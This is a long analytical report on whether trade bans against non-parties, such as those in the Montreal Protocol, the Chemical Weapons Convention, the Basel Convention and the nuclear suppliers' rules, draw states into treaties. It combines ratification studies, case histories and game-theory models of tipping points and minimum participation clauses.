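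Most states had joined the original protocol before these clauses existed, so Lundberg and colleagues studied the four amendments adopted between 1990 and 1999. Developing countries took an average of 7.8 years to ratify the London Amendment, and other countries took 4.4 years.

The researchers estimated how trade agreements affected the chance that a country that had not yet ratified would do so in a given year. Their Cox model mainly compares different countries in the same year, controlling for income group, region and developing-country status. Their Poisson model also controls for every lasting difference between countries, so it relies on changes within each country over time. The table gives the estimated increase in the yearly chance of ratification.

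| Amendment | Each trade agreement (Cox) | Each trade agreement (Poisson) | Each ozone clause (Cox) | Each ozone clause (Poisson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36% | 45% | 30% | 22% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14% | 33% | 34% | 180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5% | 61% | 10% | 112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8% | 48% | 16% | 77% |

The effect of an ozone clause is statistically significant in all four Poisson models and in none of the Cox models. Lundberg and colleagues prefer the Poisson estimates because they account for more of the differences between countries, but these estimates are probably too high. A country drops out of the data once it has ratified, and its number of trade agreements rarely falls, so its year of ratification is nearly always its year with the most agreements in the data, whatever made it ratify. A model that compares each country only with its own past will therefore tend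 to overstate the effect. The Poisson models correct only for the part of the growth in agreements that all countries shared.

The Cox estimates avoid this problem, and they suggest that trade agreements in general were associated with faster ratification, though the effect was small for the last two amendments. They do not show whether the clauses made any further difference, or rule out that the governments keenest on trade agreements were also the keenest on international treaties.

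The same paper has some evidence on whether the clauses worked as threats. It compares CFC consumption in the three years before and after countries signed 265 trade agreements. After an ordinary agreement, consumption moved closer to the protocol's limits, by about 980 tonnes on average. After an agreement with an ozone clause, it fell further below the limits. If fear of retaliation were the reason, clauses that a country could enforce through the agreement's dispute procedure should have reduced consumption more than clauses it could not. For CFCs and halons, enforceable clauses made no significant difference.

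Lundberg and colleagues point out that most countries were already within their limits, so there was little to enforce, and that the protocol was binding anyway. Alternatively, governments may have accepted these clauses because they already intended to cut their use of ozone-depleting substances.

### The trade ban and the Multilateral Fund

Statistical work on other treaties suggests that aid encourages states to join. Spilker and Koubi studied 220 treaties and 162 countries and, according to Bellelli and colleagues, found that states were more likely to ratify treaties that offered developing countries financial or technical help. The Multilateral Fund probably encouraged states to join the Montreal Protocol too.

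The Fund's effect is hard to separate from the ban's, because the Parties agreed to create the Fund within six months of the start of the import ban and made it permanent less than six weeks before the export ban. A model that lets the chance of ratification vary from year to year can detect a rise in 1992 and 1993, but cannot show how much of it was due to the Fund and how much to the ban. Rich countries might have provided a comparison, since they faced the ban with no prospect of payment, but the largest of them had ratified before it began.

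Comparing developing countries with each other does not solve the problem either. A country that used a lot of CFCs had more to lose from the ban, and it could also expect more money from the Fund for converting its factories. A finding that heavy users joined sooner would therefore support both explanations.

Wagner's approach is slightly better at separating the influence of trading partners from that of the Fund. The Fund was open to developing countries whoever they traded with, so the offer of money does not by itself explain why a state would join sooner when its trading partners had joined. But those partners may have joined for the money. Suppose India joined because of the Fund, and its accession then led some of its customers to join. The estimates would count the customers' decisions as complementarity, because they measure how far one accession led to others, whatever caused the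 first.

The 1999 Beijing Amendment's ban on trading HCFCs with non-parties offers a cleaner test because it took effect in January 2004, long after the Fund had started work. If countries that traded heavily in HCFCs hurried to ratify the Copenhagen and Beijing Amendments in 2002 and 2003, while those that traded little did not, the ban is the most likely reason. Lundberg and colleagues include both amendments in their models but do not make this comparison.

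## Trade restrictions on non-parties in other treaties

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban and its payments to developing countries began so close together that researchers cannot fully separate their effects. Other agreements also restrict trade with non-parties, but they differ in how much trade a non-party loses and how easily it can get an exception. Some of these agreements have nearly universal membership, while others have failed to bring in the state whose membership mattered most.

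| Agreement | Restriction on outsiders | In effect from | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seal treaty | No imports of sealskins without an official mark | 1911 | None that hunted seals |
| CITES | Wildlife trade only with papers like those of members | 1975 | A few, mostly small |
| MARPOL | Same standards for outsiders' ships in members' ports | 1983 | A few with small fleets |
| Basel Convention | No trade in hazardous waste without a separate agreement | 1992 | United States |
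| Nuclear suppliers' rule | No new nuclear exports without inspection of all nuclear sites | 1992 | India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No trade in the most dangerous chemicals | 1997 and 2000 | Israel, Egypt, North Korea |

### Chemicals that can become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It is the closest precedent in arms control because many ingredients of these weapons are also ordinary industrial goods. Its trade rules depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry uses it, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* by Rautenbach and Kumar. Both work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty.

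Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Members may transfer them only to other members, for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas and to dye textiles. Since 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty came into force, it has barred members from trading these chemicals with non-parties, except in consumer goods packaged for retail sale. Schedule 3 covers phosgene and other chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Members may still sell these to a non-party if its government certifies who will use them and for what.

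This arrangement makes sense for keeping weapons from non-parties, but it is a poor way to get them to join, because the bans are strictest for chemicals that hardly anyone trades and do not cover the chemicals that non-parties' factories need most.

### The American chemical industry and the Senate vote

The treaty was due to come into force on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined, and American chemical companies feared becoming exporters from a non-party. On 23 April, the day before the Senate voted, a Massachusetts senator who supported the treaty quoted a letter from the heads of 53 chemical companies, who warned that staying out might jeopardise the industry's standing as the world's preferred supplier. The senator also put the loss at $600 million a year, out of total chemical exports of about $60 billion (Congressional Record, 1997).

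Jon Kyl of Arizona, who opposed the treaty, examined that estimate in a statement that the Congressional Record (1997) printed on 1 May. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had first told senators that $600 million of exports was at risk. In February its president told Kyl that this figure included imports, and that exports made up only $281 million. In March the association lowered its export figure to at most $227 million, or 0.38 per cent of the industry's total, and estimated that up to $426 million of imports would also be affected. The original $600 million was therefore about right for imports and exports combined, but more than two and a half times the revised figure for exports alone. The senator from Massachusetts was still using $600 million as the export figure six weeks after the revision.

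Even the $227 million estimate was probably too high. More than half of it came from amiton, a pesticide ingredient that the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada had banned. According to Kyl, much of the trade was with African countries that had not signed the treaty. The United States could have kept those sales by staying out of the treaty. If it joined and its customers did not, it would have had to end them in 2000. The amiton figure is also odd, because the British company ICI had withdrawn the substance from sale in the 1950s for being too poisonous. The customs category behind the estimate may have included other pesticides.

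Kyl also pointed out that the association had not asked its own members what they sold, and that none of them had warned shareholders of a loss. The association replied that its members had no legal duty to warn shareholders, partly because rejecting the treaty would not affect more than 10 per cent of any member's sales. Another opponent, James Inhofe of Oklahoma, objected that the association represented only 192 large companies, while thousands of smaller ones would find the treaty's requirements harder to bear. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry wanted to sell more chemicals to countries such as Iran. But it accepted that the association's members would face tighter limits on exports if the United States stayed out.

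The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. The threat to less than half a per cent of one industry's exports seems unlikely to have decided the vote. The senators argued far more about whether inspectors could detect cheating and whether Russia would comply than about trade. Supporters had also agreed to 28 conditions, and Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president in 1996, had endorsed the treaty the day before the vote.

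The trade rule probably mattered more through the lobbying it encouraged. Chemical companies would have to open their plants to foreign inspectors, so opponents of the treaty could have expected them to resist it. Instead, the companies campaigned for it, which made it much harder to argue that the treaty would ruin American business. A penalty that is trivial for a country can still influence its government if it falls on an industry with good access to politicians.

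### States that saw chemical weapons as protection

The rule had a harder test in the Middle East. When the treaty opened for signature in 1993, Egypt announced that it would not join until Israel gave up its presumed nuclear weapons by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and urged other Arab states to do the same. Mills (2002), in *Preventing Chemical Warfare and Terrorism*, reports that thirteen members of the Arab League had joined anyway. She thinks the Gulf states cared more about economic development and avoiding trade restrictions than about Arab unity. They and Jordan also wanted the help the treaty promises to a member attacked with chemical weapons.

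Mills cites no official who said that trade was the deciding factor. Jordan and most of the Gulf states had joined by the end of 1997, more than two years before the Schedule 2 ban began. They may have been anticipating the ban, but she also finds that it had little effect on the region once it was in force.

A ban on Schedule 3 chemicals would have been more serious for Israel, whose textile and construction industries imported 5,000 tons of them a year. The head of the OPCW called for such a ban in September 2001, and members were due to consider it in 2002. Mills gives an estimated cost to Israel of $100–200 million, less than 0.2 per cent of its economy at the time. Egypt had even less to lose, because it used much of its chemical production at home. Israel's trade ministry favoured ratification, but its defence ministry resisted. The members never adopted the ban, so nobody knows whether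 it would have led Israel to ratify.

WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for student delegates, reprints an OPCW paper that gives the number of members as 193. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. The seven Arab League members that Mills listed as still following Egypt's policy have all since joined. Trade in chemicals had little to do with the two best-known cases, Libya and Syria. Libya joined in 2004 after agreeing with the United States and Britain to give up its weapons programmes. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus.

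Rautenbach and Kumar write that the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade measures have promoted universal membership, but they offer no evidence for this. The measures may have helped persuade states that had no chemical weapons and valued an easy supply of chemicals. They have not persuaded Egypt or Israel, which see a security reason to stay out. Members seem willing to enforce the restrictions, even against friendly states. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an American export regulation, bans the sale of Schedule 1 chemicals to all non-parties, including Israel.

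### Hazardous waste and the separate agreements

The Basel Convention of 1989 is meant to stop countries from sending hazardous waste to places that cannot handle it safely. Article 4 bars members from exporting waste to non-parties or importing it from them. About 190 states have joined. The United States signed in 1990 and the Senate consented in 1992, but the country is still not a party because Congress has never passed the laws needed to carry out the treaty.

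The United States has lost little by this, because Article 11 lets a member trade waste with an outsider under a separate agreement. As de Anzizu explains, such an agreement must be no less environmentally sound than the convention and take the interests of developing countries into account. The United States sends most of its hazardous waste exports to Canada and Mexico, and it already had agreements with both when the convention came into force. An arrangement among OECD members covers trade with other rich countries. When the Basel members extended their controls to most plastic scrap from 2021, the United States and Canada signed another arrangement so they could keep trading it with each other.

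The Montreal Protocol's exception for non-parties is much harder to use than the Basel Convention's, because all the Parties decide together whether a state qualifies. Under the Basel Convention, each party can make its own agreement with a non-party, covering only the waste the two countries trade. De Anzizu adds that the convention's secretariat has no power to check these agreements, so countries can use them to get around the rules.

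Letting each member decide also creates a free-rider problem among the members. When Canada trades with the United States, it gets the whole benefit, but all the members share the harm of weaker pressure on the United States to join. Every other member with American customers or suppliers can reason the same way. A treaty might avoid this by requiring all its members to approve each exception, though the nuclear suppliers had such a rule and still gave in and approved one.

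Congress has been the obstacle in Washington, and it might have done nothing even if the trade had stopped, so the exception is not solely to blame. But if American companies had lost their outlets in Canada and Mexico, they would have had a reason to lobby for the treaty, as the chemical companies did in 1997. Most of the states that did join were developing countries seeking protection from foreign waste, so their membership is weak evidence of the penalty's effect.

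### Nuclear exports and the exception for India

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounts by the International Atomic Energy Agency, on all their nuclear material. The treaty allows members to sell nuclear fuel or equipment to a non-party if the agency can inspect what they sell, even if the buyer has other sites that are closed to inspectors.

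In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for sales but cannot legally bind its members. In 1992 the group agreed to make no new sales to a country outside the five nuclear powers unless it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear sites, so a buyer had to accept the main obligation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even if it never joined.

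Argentina and Brazil had agreed to such safeguards in 1991 and later joined the treaty. Germany had supplied reactors to both and announced in 1990 that it would require full safeguards for new sales, so pressure from suppliers may have contributed. But civilian governments had recently replaced military ones in both countries and were ending the rivalry between them, which probably explains more than supplier pressure does. South Africa joined in 1991, as apartheid was ending, after dismantling its nuclear bombs.

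India neither joined the treaty nor accepted full safeguards. It built its own reactors, but its mines could not supply enough uranium, and by 2008 many of the reactors were running well below capacity. The suppliers' rule was therefore hurting India considerably when the United States asked the group to make an exception. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner against China, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors.

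The group decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have refused. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted at first but gave way, and on 6 September 2008 the group exempted India. In return, India opened 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test. It kept the other eight outside safeguards, kept its weapons and stayed out of the treaty. It has since bought uranium from countries including Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada.

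The suppliers held out against India for sixteen years, longer than sceptics of such rules might expect. They gave in when the United States, the most powerful of them, decided that good relations and trade with India mattered more than getting it to sign the treaty. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China nevertheless agreed to build two more reactors there, arguing that they were covered by a contract from before it joined the group. Other governments outside the treaty could conclude that, if their markets are large enough, they can wait for the suppliers to change their minds.

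### Sealskins, wildlife and oil tankers

The fur seal treaty of 1911 is the oldest of these agreements and one of the most successful. Hunters in the open sea were killing North Pacific seals faster than the herds could recover, including many nursing females, whose pups then starved. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, agreed to end hunting at sea and to bar imports of North Pacific sealskins that did not carry an official mark. London was the centre of the sealskin trade, so a hunter from any other country would have had few places to sell skins. The largest herd grew from fewer than 200,000 animals to well over a million by 1940.

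All four governments negotiated the treaty, so the import ban did not bring them into it. Canada and Japan gave up hunting at sea in return for a share of the skins that the United States and Russia took on land. The ban was meant to stop hunters from registering their ships in a fifth country, and none did so on any significant scale. Japan withdrew in 1941, which suggests that the ban and the shared skins were not enough to keep a member that had stronger reasons to leave.

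CITES regulates trade in endangered plants and animals through permits. Article X lets members trade with a non-party whose authorities issue comparable documents. De Anzizu describes how wildlife traders exploited this by sending animals and skins through non-parties, which supplied documents that made illegal goods look legal. In 1994 the members decided to accept a non-party's documents only if it had told the secretariat which of its authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them.

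Almost every state now belongs to CITES, even though non-parties can still trade. Neumayer also found that trading countries were more likely to take part. Both patterns may have a cause other than the threat of exclusion. A country that wants to export wildlife legally has to issue much the same papers whether it joins or not, so it avoids little paperwork by staying out, while joining gives it a vote on which species to protect.

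The MARPOL convention on pollution from ships came into force in 1983. Tankers used to fill their empty oil tanks with seawater for stability and pump the oily water into the sea before loading again. Under MARPOL, large new tankers need separate tanks for this water. Members must not treat ships from non-parties more favourably than their own, and they can detain a tanker that breaks the rule. Shipowners therefore could not escape the rule by registering their ships in a non-party, since the ships still had to unload in the ports of the large oil importers.

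Liberia and Panama, where many owners register their ships to avoid costly rules, both joined in the 1980s. They had little reason to stay out once their ships had to meet the standard anyway. Each port that enforced the rule made old-style tankers less useful and harder to resell, so owners had more reason to comply as membership grew, much as the Montreal Protocol's ban did more harm to outsiders as more states joined. MARPOL did this without forbidding any trade. It worked because the tanks were part of the ship, so port inspectors could see them.

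### The proposal for plastics

Governments have been negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution since 2022. Before the second round in 2023, the European Union, Norway, Ecuador and several others proposed provisions on trade with non-parties. De Anzizu recommends that if the treaty bans or phases out certain plastics, parties should also ban or restrict trade in them with non-parties. De Anzizu also suggests considering a complete ban on imports from non-parties of all the plastics, raw materials and waste that the treaty covers.

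The complete ban is hard to reconcile with the note's legal advice that restrictions on outsiders should mirror those among members to avoid breaking world trade rules. Members would presumably still sell one another many of the plastics that the treaty regulates but does not ban, so a ban on buying the same plastics from outsiders would be discriminatory. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because most traded goods have plastic in their parts or packaging.

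Neither the proposal nor the treaty has made much progress. *Binding the flows* (2025) argues that trade has stayed a marginal topic in the talks. A negotiating session in Geneva ended without agreement in August 2025, which *Deadlock at INC-5.2* (De-la-Torre and Walker, 2026) attributes partly to geopolitics. The campaign group EIA (2026) reports that Julio Cordano of Chile has since become chair and begun informal dialogues in Kyoto. In July, according to the conservation union IUCN (2026), questions about the treaty's procedure and content were still open, including the status of two earlier drafts.

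Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns* quotes a lawyer who objects that a text from Cordano removes monitoring and data on production and consumption. Without such data, parties could not easily tell whether a non-party met the treaty's standards and should be exempt from a trade ban.

### What the successful cases have in common

The restrictions on sealskins and tankers worked best, and they resemble the Montreal Protocol's ban. In all three cases, members controlled a market that outsiders could not easily replace: London's fur trade, the oil importers' ports, and most of the world's demand for CFCs. Egypt and Israel, by contrast, could still buy the industrial chemicals they needed most.

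Non-parties also had no easy way to keep their trade. A tanker from a non-party needed the same tanks as any other, and a state outside the Montreal Protocol had to meet its limits to qualify for an exemption. By contrast, the United States and India kept or regained their trade without accepting the main obligations of the treaties they had refused to join. Both were important enough that members wanted to make a deal with them.

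States gave up little by joining compared with what they stood to lose by staying out, often because other members compensated them. Canada and Japan received sealskins, and developing countries received money to replace CFCs. None of these treaties required a government to give up weapons that it thought its survival might depend on. That difference may explain the results better than the wording of any trade rule, but there are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

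## The game theory of how a trade penalty creates a tipping point

Real treaties differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much the trade rule mattered in any of them. In a mathematical model, an economist can change the value of trade or the cost of joining while holding everything else fixed. This can show what has to be true for a trade ban to work, although it cannot show that the Montreal Protocol's ban worked.

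### Barrett's model of a trade ban

Scott Barrett published the first formal analysis in 1997, in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*. In a survey of research on trade and the environment, Sturm (2003) describes the model as having many identical countries with one firm each. The firms all make the same product and can sell it in every country at no transport cost. Production causes cross-border pollution, which firms can reduce at a cost.

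Governments first decide whether to join a treaty. They then set emission standards, with members choosing theirs to maximise their combined welfare, and finally firms compete. Without a trade rule, only a few countries join. If the members ban all trade with non-members, universal membership becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning no country can do better by changing only its own choice. In that equilibrium, the ban doesn't stop any trade because every country is a member.

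In this model, an outsider loses foreign competition. Suppose there are ten countries, each with one firm that can make the product for $20 a unit. Consumers in each country would take 100 units if the product were free, and one fewer for every dollar on the price. If all ten firms sell in a country, and each decides how much to sell given what the others are selling, the price there settles at about $27. If a country can't trade with anyone, its own firm is the only seller and will charge the monopoly price of $60.

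The isolated country is about $774 worse off than it would be inside the treaty, counting consumers' gains and the firm's profits but not the cost of the clean-up. But an outsider loses far less if it has other outsiders to trade with. When five others are in the treaty, joining gains a country only $24 from trade, because it would move from a trading group of five to a group of six. The gain rises to $160 with seven others inside and $324 with eight. A country that could save $200 by not cleaning up would therefore wait until eight others had joined.

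The ban discourages joining until about half the countries are members, so the countries could also end up with no treaty. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) summarizes Barrett's model as combining the ban with a minimum participation clause.

### A formula for the tipping point

Barrett and Dannenberg use a simpler model, which replaces firms and prices with a fixed value for each trading relationship. There are N identical countries. When two of them trade freely, each gets b. When each puts a tariff on the other's goods, each gets only c.

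The countries also decide whether to contribute to a global public good. A contribution is worth β to every country, including the one that makes it. A country that does not contribute keeps α, which is more than β but less than βN, the benefit each would get if all N contributed. Free riding therefore leaves a country better off by α − β, whatever the others do.

The treaty links the two issues. Its members contribute, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on everyone else. The non-members do not contribute. They trade freely among themselves and retaliate with tariffs on the members. If k other countries have joined, a country that joins gets

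β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − k − 1)

and a country that stays out gets

α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + ck.

The benefit from the k other contributions, βk, appears in both expressions and cancels out. The gain from joining is then

(b − c)(2k − (N − 1)) − (α − β).

Every additional member raises this gain by 2(b − c), because a country that joins has one more free-trading partner and a country that stays out has one fewer. The gain is zero, and the country is indifferent, when

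k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c)).

This is the tipping point. It is useful only if the last outsider would want to join, which requires that

(b − c)(N − 1) > α − β.

The gain from having free trade with all the other countries, rather than a tariff war against all of them, must exceed what a country saves by free riding.

The ten-country example at the beginning fits the formula. Each trading relationship was worth $1 billion and free riding saved $3 billion, so the tipping point was 4.5 + 1.5, or six other members. Nobody retaliated in that example, but the arithmetic is the same because a complete ban deprives both sides of their trade.

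### Two examples with five countries

Barrett and Dannenberg give an example with five countries, where α = 5, β = 2 and c = 0, so free riding saves a country 3. If free trade with each partner is worth 3, the tipping point is 2.5, and a country wants to join once three others have. If free trade is worth only 1, the tipping point is 3.5, and a country joins only if all four others have. The table shows what a country gets in each case.

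| Other members | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade worth 3: join | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Trade worth 3: stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Trade worth 1: join | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Trade worth 1: stay out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

In both cases every country does better if all five join than if none does. More valuable trade makes the tipping point easier to reach, but failure then does more harm. Suppose only two countries join. If trade is worth 3, the members get 7 each and the outsiders 15, so all five get less than the 17 each would have had without a treaty. If trade is worth 1, the two members get 5 each instead of 9, but the three outsiders get 11 each. The outsiders gain from the failed treaty because the members' contributions are worth more to them than the trade they lose.

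### Why staying out is the safer choice

When half of the other countries have joined the treaty, a country that joins gains exactly as much trade as it loses. It therefore does better to stay out and keep the saving from free riding. The tipping point must be above half, however valuable trade is.

If a government has no idea what the others will do and treats each of them as equally likely to join or stay out, it expects half of them to join on average. In the five-country examples, that means two others. The payoffs in the table are then 12 for joining and 15 for staying out if trade is worth 3, and 8 and 11 if it is worth 1. In both cases joining lowers the government's payoff by 3 on average, which is exactly the gain from free riding. Game theorists call nobody joining the risk-dominant outcome, because staying out is the better choice under this kind of uncertainty. They call everybody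 joining the payoff-dominant outcome, because all the countries prefer it.

If trade is worth 3, a government should join only if it thinks each of the others is more than 62.5 per cent likely to join. If trade is worth 1, the threshold is 87.5 per cent. The threshold moves closer to 50 per cent as trade becomes more valuable, but never falls below it. *Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022) concludes that countries which independently link trade to the supply of public goods cannot rely on reaching the good outcome, even in the best case.

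A trade penalty can also break up a small treaty that would have survived without one. In the five-country examples, three countries could agree to contribute without any trade rule. Each would get 6 from the public good instead of the 5 it keeps when nobody contributes, and none would leave if it expected the other two to stop contributing as well. Suppose these three add tariffs against the other two, who retaliate. If trade is worth 3, three members are enough to make the outsiders join. If trade is worth 1, the outsiders stay out, and the members get 8 each, less than the 9 they would have had with free trade and no treaty.

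Hagen and Schneider find the same pattern in a model where each country chooses how much to reduce its emissions. When outsiders can retaliate, trade sanctions help hold together treaties above a certain size but weaken smaller ones. Having no treaty is always stable. Countries that want to use a trade penalty may therefore do better to recruit members before they introduce it.

### If outsiders cannot retaliate

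Some economists have assumed that outsiders would accept tariffs without responding, which makes a trade penalty look much more effective. A country that is alone in imposing a tariff may even gain. Hagen and Schneider explain that a large importer's tariff reduces demand for the foreign product and so lowers the price the importer pays for it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's notation, the country imposing the tariff gets a, which is more than b, and its target gets d, which is less than c.

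The result depends on whether each of two gains exceeds the saving from free riding. The first is what a lone member would gain by putting tariffs on all the others, (a − b)(N − 1). The second is what the last outsider would gain by escaping everyone's tariffs, (b − d)(N − 1). Since each gain can be larger or smaller than the saving, there are four possible games.

| Lone member's gain from tariffs | Last outsider's gain from escaping them | Game | Who joins |
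|---|---|---|---|
| Less than free riding saves | Less than free riding saves | Prisoners' dilemma | Nobody |
| More | Less | Chicken | Some |
| Less | More | Coordination | Nobody or everybody |
| More | More | Cooperation | Everybody |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the treaty version, a country wants to join if few others have, because it can then tax many outsiders' goods, but prefers to stay out if many have joined. This case is unlikely because it requires the country imposing a tariff to gain more than the target loses. In standard trade theory, a tariff on otherwise free trade reduces the two countries' combined income, so the target must lose more than the other country gains.

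In the cooperation game, even the first country gains by joining, so there is no tipping point. For the same five countries, with trade worth 3, a = 4 and d = −1, a lone member gains 4 from its tariffs and gives up 3 by contributing. If a is 3.5 instead, its tariffs bring in only 2, so it needs one other member before it gains by joining, compared with three when outsiders retaliate.

Retaliation takes away a member's gain from its tariffs and reduces what outsiders lose, since they now get c instead of d from each member. Joining is therefore less attractive at every level of membership, including the extremes, where a lone member faces retaliation from everyone and a lone outsider can retaliate against everyone. As a result, the tipping point can only rise. Chicken becomes a prisoners' dilemma, while the coordination and cooperation games become either a prisoners' dilemma or a coordination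 game with a tipping point above half.

A treaty could forbid retaliation, but Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that outsiders would obey. A country refrains from imposing tariffs because it expects its partners to do the same, and an outsider already facing tariffs no longer has that reason. For a complete trade ban like the one in the Montreal Protocol, whether outsiders retaliate makes little difference.

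### How a minimum participation clause removes the risk

A minimum participation clause can solve the coordination problem if countries set the threshold correctly. In the example where trade is worth 3, suppose the treaty binds its members only if at least three countries sign. Until then, nobody has to contribute or impose tariffs, and every country gets 17.

The proof works backwards from the last decision. Suppose three countries have signed. If one of the remaining two stays out, the other gets 17 by joining and 14 by staying out. If one joins, the other gets 22 by joining and 13 by staying out. Each does better by joining, whatever the other does, so both join and all five countries get 22 each. Knowing this, the three signatories want the treaty to take effect.

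A government deciding whether to sign at the start gets 17 if fewer than two others sign, because the treaty fails whatever the government does. If exactly two others sign, its signature brings the treaty into force and raises its payoff from 17 to 22. If three or more others sign, the treaty takes effect without its signature, and it will end up joining for the same 22. Signing never lowers its payoff and sometimes raises it, so the clause works even for a government that knows nothing about the others' intentions.

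The argument depends on the remaining countries seeing their own interest and acting on it. If two of them stayed out, the three members would get only 12 each. Requiring a fourth signature would remove this danger, because four members get 17 each even if the fifth country never joins, the same as with no treaty. But two governments could then block the treaty by refusing to sign, whereas it would take three to block it if only three signatures were required. If trade is worth 1, the right number of required signatures is four. The fifth country then prefers to join, and if it mistakenly stays out, the members still get 11 each, compared with 9 without a treaty.

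The proof also assumes that countries keep to a treaty once it is in force, including its rule on tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg consider this weaker than assuming a worldwide promise not to retaliate, because it binds only countries that chose to sign.

Instead of using a trade penalty, the treaty could require all five signatures. Every country would then know that its own refusal would stop the treaty, so it would do better by signing. But the requirement is hard to believe. If one country refused, the other four could still get 8 each from the public good by going ahead, but only 5 by giving up. The country that refused could therefore expect them to drop the requirement, and would then get 13. In his 1999 article, Barrett makes a similar point about treaties in general, stressing that the parties can renegotiate and often do.

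Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, studied a game in which countries choose the treaty's minimum participation clause themselves. They found that countries would accept a binding clause even though each has a reason to free ride, but that the resulting treaty includes only some of them. With a trade penalty, the clause only has to bring in enough countries to reach the tipping point, because the rest then want to join.

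### A country that can supply itself

So far we have assumed that all countries are identical, so a penalty that persuades one can persuade them all. In reality, some would lose less from a penalty than others. Eichner and Pethig (2014), in *Forging a global environmental agreement through trade sanctions on free riders?*, report that in 2010 Chui Ying extended Barrett's 1997 model to unequal countries and found that sanctions could not bring in every country.

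Eichner and Pethig modeled two groups of countries that trade fuel and consumer goods but differ in how much fuel they want or how much climate change harms them. They asked whether the last outsider would join if all the others threatened to stop trading with it. In some of their numerical examples, the country joined only because of the threatened embargo. In others, it would have joined anyway, or it stayed out with or without the threat. There were also cases in which a country that would have joined under free trade preferred to stay out under an embargo. These examples show that all four results are possible, but not how common each would be.

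The five-country model shows why self-supply matters. Suppose one country can make most of the traded goods itself, so free trade with each partner is worth only 0.5 to it. Even if all four others have joined, it gets 12 by joining and 13 by staying out. Of the 12, 10 comes from the public good and 2 from trade. Its tipping point under the formula is five other members, but there are only four other countries, so the trade penalty alone will never bring it in.

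A side payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade the country to join. Without the trade penalty, the payment would have to be more than 3, the full saving from free riding. The payment needed also depends on how many other countries have joined. With the penalty in place but only three others in the treaty, it would have to be more than 2.

The other four countries can easily afford to pay the fifth to join if trade with it is worth as much to them as trade with anyone else. If that value is 3, each of the four gets 17 without the fifth country and 22 with it. If the value is 1, they may have to pay, because without the fifth country each member gets 11 but could get 12 by leaving, and the treaty would collapse. Once the fifth country joins, each of the four gets 14 minus its share of the payment, which need be only a little over 0.25.

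Each member would still prefer the others to pay. Barrett argues in his 1999 article that side payments alone achieve almost nothing where a treaty needs enforcement, because someone must make the rich countries pay. He thinks making them pay was the harder task for the Montreal Protocol once it had created the Multilateral Fund. The trade penalty can also help with this if the treaty makes paying a condition of membership. In the example where trade is worth 1, a member that left to avoid paying would get at most 13, so it would rather contribute anything up to 1 than face the other members' tariffs.

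## When a threat to cut off trade is believable

The five-country examples assumed that members would impose the treaty's tariffs. In practice, a government decides whether to impose the penalty after the outsider has refused to join. By then the threat has failed, and the member will lose sales, supplies or both if it cuts off trade. If the outsider expects members to back down, it will act as though the treaty had no penalty. A threat is credible if whoever makes it would want to carry it out when the time came.

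### Leakage and the ozone threat

Barrett attributes the credibility of the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade mainly to leakage, the movement of CFC production abroad. A ban that prevented leakage benefited the Parties that imposed it. Leakage normally makes free riding worse because it undoes the work of countries that act alone, and Barrett finds it ironic that leakage also gives those countries a reason to punish free riders.

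In the ten-country example, suppose nine countries have joined and banning trade with the tenth costs each member $1 billion. Without the ban, factories would move to the tenth country, and each member would lose $700 million of business in its own market and $500 million of environmental benefit. The ban prevents this $1.2 billion loss at a cost of $1 billion per member, so the nine are better off imposing it.

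But a single member might still prefer to resume trade. If it alone did so, it would regain $1 billion and lose the $700 million of business. The other eight bans would still prevent most of the pollution, so the member would lose only about $56 million of environmental benefit. Enforcement is then also a public good, as in the title of the law article *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*. The Montreal Protocol reduced this temptation by requiring every Party to impose the ban, whereas the Basel Convention lets each member make its own exceptions.

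Leakage explains the protocol's import ban better than its export ban. Manufacturers usually welcome a ban on competing imports, but they lose customers under a ban on exports. CFC exporters had unusually little to lose, because the Parties were phasing out CFC production anyway. Members of a treaty that keeps an industry running and only restricts who may buy from it would give up sales they could otherwise have continued.

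The formal support for Barrett's argument is less clear. He cites his 1999 chapter on the credibility of trade sanctions, which Eichner and Pethig summarise as showing that a trade ban is effective but not credible. His use of the chapter and their summary could both be right if a ban's credibility depends on how much leakage it prevents.

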